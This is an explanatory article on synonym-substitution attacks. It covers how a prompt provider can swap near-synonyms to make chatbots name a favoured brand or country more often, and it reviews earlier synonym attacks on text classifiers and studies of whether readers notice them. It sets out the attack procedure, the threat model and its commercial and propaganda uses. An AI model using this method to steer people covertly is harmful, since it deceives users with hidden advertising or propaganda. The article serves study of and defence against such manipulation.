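# Synonym substitution in prompts as a covert way to steer what language models mention

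## How the wording of a prompt affects which names a chatbot gives

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, answer requests written in ordinary language, called prompts. When a prompt asks for a recommendation or a judgement (a television, a bank, the most influential US president), any names in the answer depend partly on the prompt's exact wording. Replacing a few words with near-synonyms can change how often a model names a particular brand, party or country, although most readers would consider the two versions the same question. Many people use prompts that somebody else wrote, from a prompt library, a writing tool or the row of suggestions above a chat box. Whoever supplies those prompts can choose synonyms that make the model more likely to mention a name they favour.

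Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues (2025) measured one such change in *LLM Whisperer*, using Gemma, a model that Google released for anyone to download. They tested a version with seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that Google had tuned to follow instructions. It is small and old by the standards of late 2026. Their first prompt began "Looking for guidance on choosing the best TV; could you recommend one" and went on to ask for additional details such as display type and audio quality. Their second prompt changed only three words, replacing "best" with "ultimate", "recommend" with "suggest" and "additional" with "extra". Samsung appeared in 31.1% of the answers to the first prompt and 83.9% of the answers to the second.

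That rise of 52.8 percentage points is at the top end of the results. Across the six models in the study, the average rise for brands was only 0.43 to 2.05 percentage points.

### Why one prompt gives many answers

A model has no stored answer to the television question. It builds a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it takes in the prompt plus the reply so far and computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, gives the standard formula:

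$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_{u}\exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. A low temperature stretches the gaps between logits and pushes most of the probability onto the leading token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reply has got as far as "I'd go with" and that only three tokens are in the running:

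| Next token | Logit | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG | 2 | 66.5% | 77.1% | 96.4% |
| Samsung | 1 | 24.5% | 18.5% | 3.4% |
| Sony | 0 | 9.0% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

The software samples one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the reply and repeats the process with the longer text. Many systems sample only from the most likely tokens, using the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least some threshold.

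The model uses the prompt to calculate the logits at every step, so changing an adjective in the prompt changes the logits somewhat. If new wording raised Samsung's logit from 1 to 2.5 and left the other two unchanged, Samsung's share at a temperature of 0.7 (Gemma's default in the tests by Lin and colleagues) would rise from 18.5% to 65.9%, with no change to the model's parameters.

Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top token, real servers often give different replies to the same prompt. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". This happened because the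 server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. The resulting rounding errors shift the logits just enough to flip a near-tie. When the team fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 replies were identical.

People who use commercial chatbots see much more variation than that. SparkToro, a market-research company, repeatedly gave the same prompts to ChatGPT and Google's AI search features. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* (2026), the chance of getting the same list of brands twice was below one in 100. How often a brand appeared over many runs varied less than its position in the list.

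### Counting mentions

One answer shows very little about whether a chatbot favours Samsung. A better measure is how often it names Samsung, which takes many samples to estimate.

A target concept is the brand, party, country or person that an attacker wants the model to name more often. Its target words are the words that count as naming it, such as "Apple" and "MacBook" for Apple as a laptop maker. The mention rate is the share of sampled responses to a prompt that contain at least one target word. Lin and colleagues sampled 1,000 responses per prompt from each model and searched the first 64 tokens of each response, roughly the first two or three sentences. The figure of 31.1% means that 311 of Gemma's 1,000 responses named Samsung within those tokens.

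A response can name several brands, so the mention rates of rivals need not add up to 100%. Averaged over the study's smartphone prompts, Gemma named Apple in about 90% of responses, Google in 22% and Samsung in 9%. The instruction-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3 named Samsung in 33% and Apple in 15%. Counting words also ignores what a response says about a brand. Some of Gemma's answers about language models credited Google with GPT-4, which is OpenAI's, and these answers count as mentions of Google. A warning against Samsung would likewise count as a mention of Samsung.

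Measured rates also vary by chance. With 1,000 responses, a measured rate near 30% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way at the 95% level. The Samsung jump is far larger than that, but a rise of one or two points is within the margin, so only an average over hundreds of prompt pairs can establish an effect of the average size. Lin and colleagues report much closer agreement in a pilot, where two batches of 500 responses never differed by more than four mentions for any of 16 combinations of prompt, concept and model. But at a true rate of 30%, two such batches would typically differ by about a dozen mentions, so the pilot combinations probably had rates close to zero or 100%, and the three-point margin is the safer guide.

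Other researchers use fewer samples. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) used 40 repeats for each of five product categories on each of six models, with web search off. With 40 repeats, a measured rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify a category's dominant brands, but it would miss most effects of changing an adjective.

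Żatuchin, who counted how many brands each answer named, also found that telling two wordings of one question apart takes more sampling than telling two questions apart. With 250 different questions, five runs of each gave a reliability of 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the questions differed enough for a few runs to distinguish them. With five versions of a single question about gifts, five runs of each gave 0.27, with an uncertainty range of 0 to 0.52. These figures are corrected, because the paper's first release included synthetic data. The gift question supplied only 150 answers from one model, so the exact value matters less than the fact that it was lower.

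### Synonyms, paraphrases and changed questions

The base prompt is the prompt before any words are replaced. The perturbed prompt is the same text after somebody has replaced some of its words with synonyms chosen to favour the target concept. A paraphrase rewords the whole request and may alter its details. For example, one pair of paraphrases in the study by Lin and colleagues concerns VPNs, services that encrypt a user's internet traffic. The first asks for the best choice for privacy and security, while the second also asks for reliable performance and ease of use. If the two prompts lead a chatbot to name different brands, this may be because they ask for different things. That is less likely with synonym swaps but still possible, since "ultimate" doesn't mean quite the same thing as "best".

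Changing a single verb in a prompt can change which brand a chatbot names. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, put short questions about 42 product categories to 102 current models. When asked to name a running-shoe brand, the models most often answered Nike; when asked to recommend one, they most often answered Brooks. The most common answer differed between "name" and "recommend" in 16 of the 42 categories. This is weak evidence about synonyms, because naming a brand means saying what comes to mind, while recommending one means making a judgement. A person might well answer the two requests differently.

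Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, come closer to testing pure rewording. They used GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with web search, and measured the overlap between the brands recommended in two answers by dividing the number of brands in both answers by the number in at least one. Two runs of the same prompt had an average overlap between 0.50 and 0.61. Rewordings that kept the buyer's intent, such as "best CRM" and "top CRM" (CRM is software for keeping track of customers), had an overlap of 0.288, slightly below the 0.33 for the same prompt sent to both models.

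Synonyms can't explain the whole gap, because the rewordings included changes of sentence form, the repeated runs used a separate set of prompts, and a search tool may fetch different pages for "top" than for "best". The team also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it works for Unusual, a company that deals in brands' visibility to AI. Still, nobody chose those words to help a particular brand, and an attacker searching for words that do would start with systems that are already this sensitive.

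### Open-weight models and closed services

How an attacker can search for such wordings depends on their access to the model. Gemma is an open-weight model, which means its developer publishes the parameters, also called weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run it, set the temperature and read every logit. Claude and the GPT-5 models run on servers that their makers or partners control. A user sends text and gets back text, along with any extra information the service returns.

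Companies have been cutting back on optional settings and outputs. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message stating that log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) are unavailable for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The same user still got some from GPT-5.1. Another thread, *GPT-5 models*, quotes a message stating that only the default temperature of 1 is allowed, and a user there advises leaving the setting out for GPT-5-mini. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, tells its customers that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature settings. OpenAI's reference page, *Create chat completion*, warns in general terms that support for such settings differs between models.

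Lin and colleagues use logits to choose among thousands of synonym combinations without generating answers to each, so their method works directly only on models whose logits are accessible. Against a closed service, an attacker would have to sample answers to many candidate prompts and count the mentions, or find the words on an open-weight model and hope they also work on the closed one. Restricting access to logits does not protect users, who can paste the finished prompt into any chatbot.

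### How this differs from other attacks

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a prompt or a web page, such as an order to praise a certain product, and relies on the model to follow them. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its safety rules are meant to block. Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants material in the training data and so changes the model itself.

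The perturbed television prompt does not name Samsung, instruct the model to favour any brand, or request anything that a safety rule forbids. A filter that scans prompts for suspicious commands would find an ordinary question about televisions. The model itself has not been tampered with.

The attacker needs somebody willing to use the prompt. Lin and colleagues assume that the attacker is a prompt provider, meaning anyone who writes, rewrites or suggests prompts for other people to use. This provider does not change the model's weights and cannot insert a system prompt (the standing instructions that a chatbot's operator gives it), but can test prompts before handing them over. As places where the attack could happen, they cite Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus and Microsoft's Copilot, which suggest prompts to their users, and a library of advertising prompts on the website of the web-hosting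 company GoDaddy. They do not accuse any of these companies of carrying it out. Both the prompt and the response would have to be inconspicuous enough not to arouse the user's suspicion, since a wary user can stop taking prompts from that source.

Advertisers are the obvious customers. A company that rewrites people's prompts could sell a television maker extra mentions, which would be unlabeled advertising from a seemingly neutral assistant. The extra mentions can be worth paying for even if the brand doesn't overtake its rivals. A propagandist could use the same method on political questions. Lin and colleagues tested it on several, including which country won the space race and which is the worst polluter. For the polluter question, a government would choose a rival country as the target concept.

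## 2018 to 2023: synonym attacks on text classifiers, and whether readers noticed them

Well before today's chatbots existed, researchers used synonyms to manipulate text classifiers, programs that give a text one label from a fixed set, such as "spam" or "not spam". The attacker starts with a text that the classifier labels correctly and replaces words until the classifier mislabels it. A person reading the new version should still give it the original label, because a spammer gains nothing from a message that gets past the filter but no longer makes sense to the recipient.

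The idea for synonym attacks came from image recognition, where slight changes to many pixels can make a classifier mislabel a photograph that looks the same to a person. In a text, every replaced word is visible, so the attack depends on readers accepting the new word as normal. Early papers reported that readers did, but later studies, which used more readers and asked more direct questions, mostly found that they did not.

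### A genetic algorithm for choosing the words

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, attacked two classifiers. One, a sentiment classifier, judged whether IMDB film reviews were positive or negative and was right 90% of the time. The other, a textual entailment classifier, judged whether a hypothesis followed from a premise, contradicted it or did neither, and was right 83% of the time. The attackers could only submit texts and read the probability each classifier gave to each label.

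The basic move is a single replacement. The program picks a word at random, favouring words that have many near neighbours and skipping common articles and prepositions. It then chooses a substitute as follows:

1. It finds the word's eight nearest neighbours in an embedding space, where each word is a list of numbers and words from similar contexts lie close together. Ordinary embeddings tend to put "good" near "bad", because the two turn up in the same sorts of sentence. The team therefore adjusted the embeddings with a published method that pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart. The program discards any neighbour beyond a fixed distance.
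2. A separate language model scores how well each candidate fits the surrounding words, and the program keeps the best four.
3. The program tries those four in the text and keeps whichever gives the wrong label the highest probability.

A long review usually needs several replacements, and there are far too many combinations to try them all. The genetic algorithm searches them by a rough imitation of breeding. It starts with 60 copies of the text, each with one replacement, and scores every copy by the probability of the wrong label. If the top copy already gets that label, the search is over. Otherwise the top copy goes into the next generation unchanged, and the program breeds the other 59 members from pairs of parents. A copy with score $F_i$ becomes a parent with probability

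$$P(i) = \frac{F_i}{\sum_j F_j}$$

so better copies breed more often. In crossover, the program builds a child by taking the word at each position from one parent or the other at random. Mutation then makes one more replacement in the child, by the same steps as before. The search stops after 20 generations. It counts as a failure if it runs out of generations or has to change more than 20% of a review or 25% of a hypothesis.

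In one negative review, the program changed "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying" three times, "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters". The classifier went from 78% confidence that the review was negative to 59.8% confidence that it was positive. In an entailment example, changing only "runner" to "racer" switched the prediction from entailment, which was correct, to contradiction.

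The attack succeeded on 97% of 1,000 reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average, or about 15 words in a review at the team's 100-word limit. It also succeeded on 70% of 500 entailment pairs, changing 23% of the words in the hypothesis, or about two words in a hypothesis of average length (nine words). A simpler program that made the same kind of replacement greedily, without breeding, succeeded on only 52% of reviews and changed more words (19%).

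Alzantot and colleagues then asked 20 volunteers to label 100 altered reviews as positive or negative, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment. The volunteers also compared each altered review with its original on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, which the team described as a small difference, though it is close to the scale's midpoint of 2.5. The team reports no labels for the unaltered reviews, so it is unclear how much of the 7.7% disagreement came from the replacements. The team also didn't ask whether an altered review looked odd on its own, which matters when the reader has no original for comparison.

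### Faster searches and longer lists of substitutes

The genetic algorithm spends many of its queries on words that hardly affect the label. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, avoided this with a program called TextFooler, which first ranks the words by importance. It deletes each word in turn and measures how far the probability of the correct label falls:

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

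Here $F_Y(X)$ is the probability of the correct label $Y$ for the text $X$, and $X_{\setminus w}$ is the text without the word $w$. Suppose a review scores 90% negative with "dull" and 55% without it. The importance of "dull" is then 0.35. The formula has an extra term for words whose deletion changes the predicted label.

TextFooler then works down the ranking. For each word, it takes up to 50 neighbours from the same kind of adjusted embedding space and drops those that are a different part of speech. It also uses a sentence encoder, which turns a passage into a list of numbers, to compare the text before and after each replacement. If any remaining candidates flip the label, TextFooler picks the one among them that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stops. If none do, it uses the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct label and moves on to the next word.

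TextFooler's main target was BERT, a Google language model that the team had trained further to classify texts. On IMDB reviews, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words. Much of this drop depended on the ranking used to choose which words to replace. On a set of short film reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy to 11.5%, but replacing the same share of words at random positions cut it only to 68.3%.

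Most altered reviews didn't fool other classifiers. Jin and colleagues took IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT and gave them to two older kinds of classifier, which still labelled about 85% of them correctly. The other classifiers did worse on altered entailment examples, labelling between 55% and 58% correctly. An attacker who couldn't query the target directly would have lost much of the effect, at least on reviews.

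Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, changed both the source of substitutes and the method of searching among them. They used HowNet, a dictionary that describes more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning called sememes. Two words could replace each other if they had a sense with the same sememes. This gave 11 to 14 substitutes per word on average, compared with about three for older methods. For "pie", WordNet (a database of English words grouped by meaning) had no synonyms, while the sememe method gave dozens of substitutes, including cake and pizza but also ham and popcorn.

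They searched the possible combinations with particle swarm optimisation, which works on a group of candidate texts at once. The algorithm records the best version of each candidate so far and the best version found by the whole group. In each round, it may copy words from either record into a candidate, and it sometimes makes a random replacement as well. The attack succeeded on 98.7% of IMDB reviews against BERT while changing only 3.7% of the words.

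*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) describes an attack that needs even less information, using only the predicted label and no probabilities. The program substitutes random synonyms until the label flips, then restores as many of the original words as it can and uses a genetic algorithm to find closer substitutes for the rest. Against BERT, it succeeded on 98.9% of IMDB reviews with 3.1% of the words changed.

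All three teams had people check their altered texts. Jin and colleagues had two native speakers do each task, and they gave 92% of altered film reviews the same label as the originals. Maheshwary and colleagues reported 96% on IMDB. In the study by Zang and colleagues, paid online workers correctly labelled the sentiment of 90% of the original sentences, but only 70.5% to 72% of the altered ones.

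Some of the published substitutions are clearly not synonyms. Jin and colleagues acknowledge one that replaced "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man showing ransom money to another. Maheshwary and colleagues list examples in which a film "not necessarily" for kids became "not definitely" for kids, and ski resorts became skating resorts.

### Why the filters let in words that are not synonyms

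Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) argued in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that the high success rates came partly from loose standards. They separated conditions that earlier work had tended to treat as one, including whether the new text keeps its meaning, whether it stays grammatical and whether a reader would suspect that someone had changed it. A text can meet only some of these conditions. For example, "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" means the same as Shakespeare's line, but few readers would take it for the original.

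Morris and colleagues also objected that earlier studies had asked people whether two texts were "similar". People tend to say yes if most of the words match, even when the meaning has changed. Morris and colleagues instead asked online workers whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 4 ("agree") as the pass mark. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm 2.70.

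The attacks judge similarity by the cosine of the angle between two words' lists of numbers, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. By the team's account, TextFooler accepted any word with a cosine of at least 0.5 (the TextFooler paper itself gives 0.7), and the genetic algorithm required 0.75. To find out where people would draw the line, they showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other would generally keep a sentence's meaning. They settled on 0.9. They then rebuilt TextFooler with that cutoff, a stricter one for whole sentences and an automatic grammar checker, and attacked BERT again:

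| Reviews | Meaning kept, original filters (1–5) | Meaning kept, strict filters (1–5) | Success, original filters | Success, strict filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Most of the classifier's apparent weakness disappeared once the substitutes had to be close in meaning. The similarity cutoff for single words mattered most, and without it the attack's success rate on IMDB rose back to 87.1%. TextFooler had seemed a better attack than the genetic algorithm because the two used different filters. With the same filters, the genetic algorithm succeeded slightly more often, though it needed over 40 times as many queries.

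Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, traced the problem to the lists of candidate replacements. WordNet groups synonyms by sense. In the review sentence "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to speak well of something, and the matching synonym is "commend". "Recommend" can also mean to push for something, and WordNet lists "urge" and "advocate" for that sense. An attack that pools synonyms from all the senses may produce "I highly urge it".

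Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 news items in which one such attack had replaced a total of 26,600 words. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms for the original word as used in the text, while 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense of it. These shares are approximate because an automatic tool assigned each word's sense, and such tools make mistakes.

Embeddings did worse by this standard. Among 30 candidates from the adjusted embedding space, on average 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense and about one was a synonym in another sense. Another 1.55 were different forms of the same word, such as "recommends", and the remaining 27 were none of these. These counts probably overstate the problem, since a word can be an acceptable replacement without appearing in WordNet, which contained no replacement for "pie". But the lists that Chiang and Lee print consist largely of words that a careful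 editor would not accept as replacements.

The filters meant to remove bad candidates worked poorly. Embedding similarity scored 0.627 at separating right-sense synonyms from wrong-sense ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sentence encoders hardly distinguished synonyms from antonyms. Replacing up to ten words of a text with random common words still left the encoder's similarity score at roughly 0.8 or above, and many attacks set their cutoff for accepting a text at 0.85 or lower.

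The stricter attack of Morris and colleagues is also flawed. Its high cutoff favours swaps like "film" for "films", because different forms of one word sit very close together in the embedding space. The grammar checker doesn't reliably catch the resulting mistakes. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, the checker flagged an average of 0.97 errors. So even the low success rates in the table may overstate how well the attack works.

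### Substitutes chosen by people

People might choose better substitutes than automatic synonym lists do. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had 43 online workers attack a sentiment classifier by replacing single words in IMDB reviews, without adding or deleting any. After each change, the workers saw the classifier's new prediction, and colours showed which words influenced it most. They were told to keep the meaning and grammar intact. Separate groups of people then rated the sentiment and naturalness of the edited reviews.

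The workers flipped the label on 48.8% of 170 reviews, but raters judged that only 58% of those successes kept their original sentiment. TextFooler flipped 99.4%, and 93% of its successes kept their sentiment. Among the reviews that kept their sentiment, the raters' judgments of naturalness did not differ significantly between the human and automatic versions. People needed far fewer queries, averaging 10.9 per success, compared with 515 for TextFooler and more than 3,500 for a faster version of the genetic algorithm.

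The workers may have done poorly on sentiment more because of the task than because they lacked skill at finding synonyms. The words that most affect a sentiment classifier are often the ones that convey the reviewer's opinion to a reader, so the workers had to change those words to change the classifier's output.

A synonym swap can also change what a sentence means without changing the review's overall sentiment. One reviewer was amazed that big stars had appeared in one of the "dullest" films ever, and TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest". Raters who saw the whole altered review still gave it the most negative score possible, presumably because the rest was so hostile. They rated its naturalness 4 out of 5, against 4.5 for the original. TextFooler's 93% therefore shows that readers could still tell whether the reviewer liked the film, which is much weaker evidence than showing that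 the meaning was unchanged.

### Asking readers whether a computer had changed the text

Morris and colleagues had also run a small test in which they mixed short film reviews with versions that TextFooler had altered and asked online workers whether each one was real or computer-altered. The workers were right 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They suspected 57% of the altered reviews and 18.6% of the real ones. Accuracy fell to 58.8% when the altered versions were made with the strict filters.

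*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with 378 adults, nine attacks and more than 3,000 texts. The texts were film reviews from two collections and Yelp reviews of businesses. About half of the participants came through university networks and sites such as LinkedIn, and the rest through a paid survey platform. Of all the participants, 136 were native or bilingual English speakers, 183 had professional proficiency and 59 had limited proficiency.

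The questionnaire first defined a computer-altered text as one in which a program has replaced some words with others, without mentioning synonyms. Each participant then read five altered and five unaltered texts in mixed order, with no originals alongside. For each text they chose a sentiment and judged whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it.

| Texts | Judged computer-altered | Sentiment labelled correctly |
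|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm (faster version) | 46.5% | 84.2% |
| TextFooler | 61.5% | 85.9% |
| WordNet synonyms, greedy search | 65.5% | 74.8% |
| Sememes with particle swarm | 68.5% | 63.5% |
| All nine attacks | 60.33% | 71.86% |
| Unaltered texts | 21.43% | 88.78% |

In an even mix of altered and unaltered texts, readers with these rates of suspicion would classify about 69% correctly. Morris and colleagues had found almost exactly the same accuracy three years earlier with a different group of readers, so it is unlikely that either result was a fluke.

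Dyrmishi and colleagues stress that participants mislabelled 28.14% of altered texts. But participants also mislabelled 11.22% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points. The effect varied widely between attacks. For TextFooler, the genetic algorithm and two others, the drop in correct labels was not statistically significant. Readers of a TextFooler text could usually tell whether the review was positive, but most still thought a computer had altered it.

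In texts they had judged altered, participants identified 45.28% of the replaced words. In a separate set of altered texts, where the questionnaire told them how many words to look for, they identified 52.38%. When they compared altered texts with the originals side by side, they rated how well the meaning was kept at an average of 2.11 out of 4, where 2 meant "somehow" and 3 meant "almost".

The suspicion rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary reading, because the participants knew that a program had altered some of the texts and had to judge whether each one had been altered. They wrongly attributed changes to a computer in more than a fifth of the unaltered texts. Someone reading a Yelp review has no such warning and may put an odd word down to a careless writer.

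The texts were also short, at most 50 words, and the attacks had changed up to 40% of the words. Suspicion rose with the share of words changed, and about 63% of the suspicion judgements on altered texts concerned texts with more than a fifth of their words changed. Only about 13% concerned texts with no more than a tenth changed. But the sentiment labels were no less accurate for heavily altered texts than for lightly altered ones.

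Mozes and colleagues found a milder effect in full-length reviews, where most attacks changed 4% to 8% of the words. They asked readers how natural each review sounded, without mentioning computers. Among successful attacks that kept the sentiment, TextFooler lowered the average naturalness rating by 0.67 on a five-point scale, and the sememe attack lowered it by 0.17.

Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated "not clear" but 25.5% of those they rated "very clear", which is close to the 21.43% for unaltered texts. The comparison is imperfect because the unaltered texts also varied in clarity, but it suggests that a replacement that reads smoothly may attract little attention.

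The study's finding on grammar is harder to trust. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that texts in which participants saw grammar errors drew less suspicion than texts in which they saw none (44.6% against 73.0%). But the question on the form was whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the researchers reversed these answers in their analysis, bad grammar actually raises suspicion, as one would expect. This would also explain why participants reportedly found fewer errors as more words changed, while an automatic checker found more.

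### What changes when the text is a prompt

These studies show that readers often notice the replacements that automatic attacks on classifiers produce. They don't show whether readers would notice a few synonyms from a carefully chosen list. No study had tested such a list on people who had no reason to expect tampering.

A prompt provider has an easier task than these attackers in some respects. An attack on a classifier has to flip the label, and the search will replace "ride" with "motorbike" if no better substitute works. Someone who wants a chatbot to name Samsung more often benefits from any rise in the mention rate, so they can keep to close synonyms and accept a smaller effect. The attack by Morris and colleagues with strict filters gives an idea of how much effect is lost. Readers found its texts much harder to spot, but it rarely succeeded.

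The words replaced in a prompt also matter less to its meaning. Changing "dullest" in a film review interferes with the opinion the reader wants to know, while changing "best" to "ultimate" in a request for a television leaves the request much the same. The user normally sees only one version of the prompt and so has no original to compare it with.

On the other hand, prompts are short, so an awkward word stands out more. Lin and colleagues wrote their synonym dictionaries by hand for the 2024 attack, which avoids the worst substitutes that automatic methods produce. In 2025 they tested whether the resulting prompts made users suspicious.

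## 2024: the synonym-replacement attack on chatbot recommendations

A request for a television recommendation has several reasonable answers, such as Samsung or LG, so there is no correct label for an attacker to flip, as there is with a film review. Lin and colleagues therefore had their attacker try to make a model name the target concept in a larger share of its responses.

This aim also makes the attack harder to detect from its results. Anyone can see that a film review has been mislabelled by reading it, but a response that recommends Samsung contains no error. The bias shows only when somebody counts the mentions in many responses to both versions of the prompt.

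### Two versions of the paper

Lin and colleagues released the first version, *Sales Whisperer*, in June 2024. It dealt only with brands. The final version, *LLM Whisperer*, appeared in February 2025 for CHI, a leading human-computer interaction conference, and applies the same method to a wider range of questions and models.

| | *Sales Whisperer* | *LLM Whisperer* |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 77 product categories | 77 product categories, 11 societal topics |
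| Base prompts | 449 | 524 |
| Prompt pairs per model | 1,809 | 2,207 |
| Open-weight models attacked | 4 | 6 |

Pairs outnumber base prompts because each base prompt has a separate perturbed version for every target concept in its category. A laptop prompt, for instance, has one version that favours Apple and another that favours Dell. The team listed about four brands per product category and about five concepts per societal topic. Some societal questions are unflattering, such as which country is the worst offender against women's rights. The paper uses "recommend" for these too, although the team concedes that "denounce" may be more accurate.

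The original four models were Llama 2, two forms of Llama 3, and Gemma. The final version added a model from Mistral and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. Llama 2 and one of the Llama 3 models had no instruction tuning, so they continue a text instead of answering it as a chatbot would. The team found that these two often produced repetitive text until they reached the 4,096-token limit. The four instruction-tuned models are a better guide to what a chatbot user would see.

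The first version included a user study that covered only product prompts. The team later added societal topics but kept them out of the user study to limit harm, so the study did not test whether people notice synonym swaps in political questions.

To write the base prompts, the team asked ChatGPT to rephrase "What is the best smartphone?" (or the equivalent for each category) several times and to add details. They then removed any result that was not a true paraphrase or that looked suspicious to them. The remaining prompts are wordier than most people's own questions, and some already contain words like "ultimate" and "premier". This helps the attack because a long prompt has more words to replace than a short query like "best smartphone", and "premier" attracts less attention in a sentence that already sounds like advertising copy.

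### What the attacker can do

In security research, a threat model describes what an attacker wants and can do. The attacker in this one is a prompt provider who controls the words of a prompt but not the model's weights or the system prompt.

The prompt and the response must also be inconspicuous, so more direct methods are unsuitable. A prompt that asked for reasons to buy a Samsung would raise the mention rate far more than any synonym could, but the user would notice the bias. A hidden instruction to praise Samsung might go unnoticed in a long prompt, but a gushing answer could expose it. With synonyms, the model writes its usual kind of answer, and one brand appears more often across many users.

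Lin and colleagues describe three settings for the attack. In the simplest, a chatbot suggests prompts to its own users. The chatbot's operator could write its preferred brand into the system prompt, so the threat model fits an outside supplier of suggestions better than the operator. An operator might still prefer synonyms because they avoid putting a plainly worded instruction in a system prompt that could leak.

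The attacker might instead run a separate service that takes a user's draft and returns an improved version. These users can compare the result with their original, but they expect the wording to change. The service has to find synonyms quickly for each new draft, so it needs an automatic method.

An attacker who uses a public prompt library has more time, and could spend days looking for one effective prompt before posting it for other people to copy. The paper cites a Reddit thread in which ChatGPT users share their favourite prompts. However, the attacker cannot know which chatbot a reader will use, so the attack depends on transfer, meaning that wording found on one model also has to work on another.

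### Synonyms for shopping and for politics

The attacker also needs a list of permitted replacements. Lin and colleagues first tried existing synonym dictionaries but found that many of the suggestions did not fit. For example, WordNet gives "raw" as a synonym for "newest", which does not work in a request for the newest smartphone. "Raw" can mean "new" when it describes a recruit, so this looks like the wrong-sense fault that Chiang and Lee had found in classifier attacks.

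The team wrote two dictionaries of its own. The one for products has 94 words in 36 groups, and the one for societal topics has 38 words in 11 groups. Any word in a group can replace any other:

- The product dictionary pairs "recommend" with "suggest" and "offer" with "provide".
- The societal dictionary pairs "global" with "international" and "influence" with "impact".

Most of the words are adjectives. Verbs in a group share a tense, so "select" can become "choose" but not "chose". No word has more than seven synonyms, and groups average about 2.6 words for products and 3.5 for societal topics.

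Some poor substitutes still got through. In one example, a request for jeans with a "diverse" range of fits becomes a request for a "dissimilar" range, suitable for "dissimilar occasions". In another, the program replaced "perfect" with "ideal" but didn't change the article, which produced "a ideal blend". Three of the six synonym-replaced prompts in the paper's appendix contain a fault of this kind. An attacker could remove "dissimilar" from the dictionary and correct the article by hand, but would lose whatever the faulty wording contributed to the effect.

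### From one prompt to thousands

Once the dictionary exists, a program can generate every version of a base prompt that it allows. If the prompt contains $m$ replaceable words, and the $i$-th of them belongs to a group of $k_i$ words, the number of versions (counting the original) is

$$N = k_1 \times k_2 \times \cdots \times k_m$$

A prompt with three replaceable words, from synonym groups of two, three and five words, has 30 possible versions. One of the team's base prompts had 6,144. No group has more than eight words, so that prompt must have contained at least five replaceable words.

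The full procedure runs as follows:

1. The attacker picks a target concept and lists its target words. Lin and colleagues used one to five per concept, based on their own knowledge and on the responses they had collected. For ChatGPT as a brand, they counted "ChatGPT", "OpenAI" and "GPT".
2. The program marks every word of the base prompt that appears in the dictionary.
3. It generates every combination of replacements.
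4. It runs each candidate through the model and uses the logits to compute a loss, a number that is lower when a target word is more likely to come next.
5. It keeps the candidate with the lowest loss as the perturbed prompt.

To test the result, the team then compared the mention rates of the base prompt and the perturbed prompt.

This search is simpler than the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues because a short prompt and a small dictionary produce so few candidates that a program can score them all. Unlike TextFooler, the program does not check each candidate for grammar or meaning. The dictionary is supposed to make those checks unnecessary, but without them the ungrammatical phrase "a ideal blend" got through.

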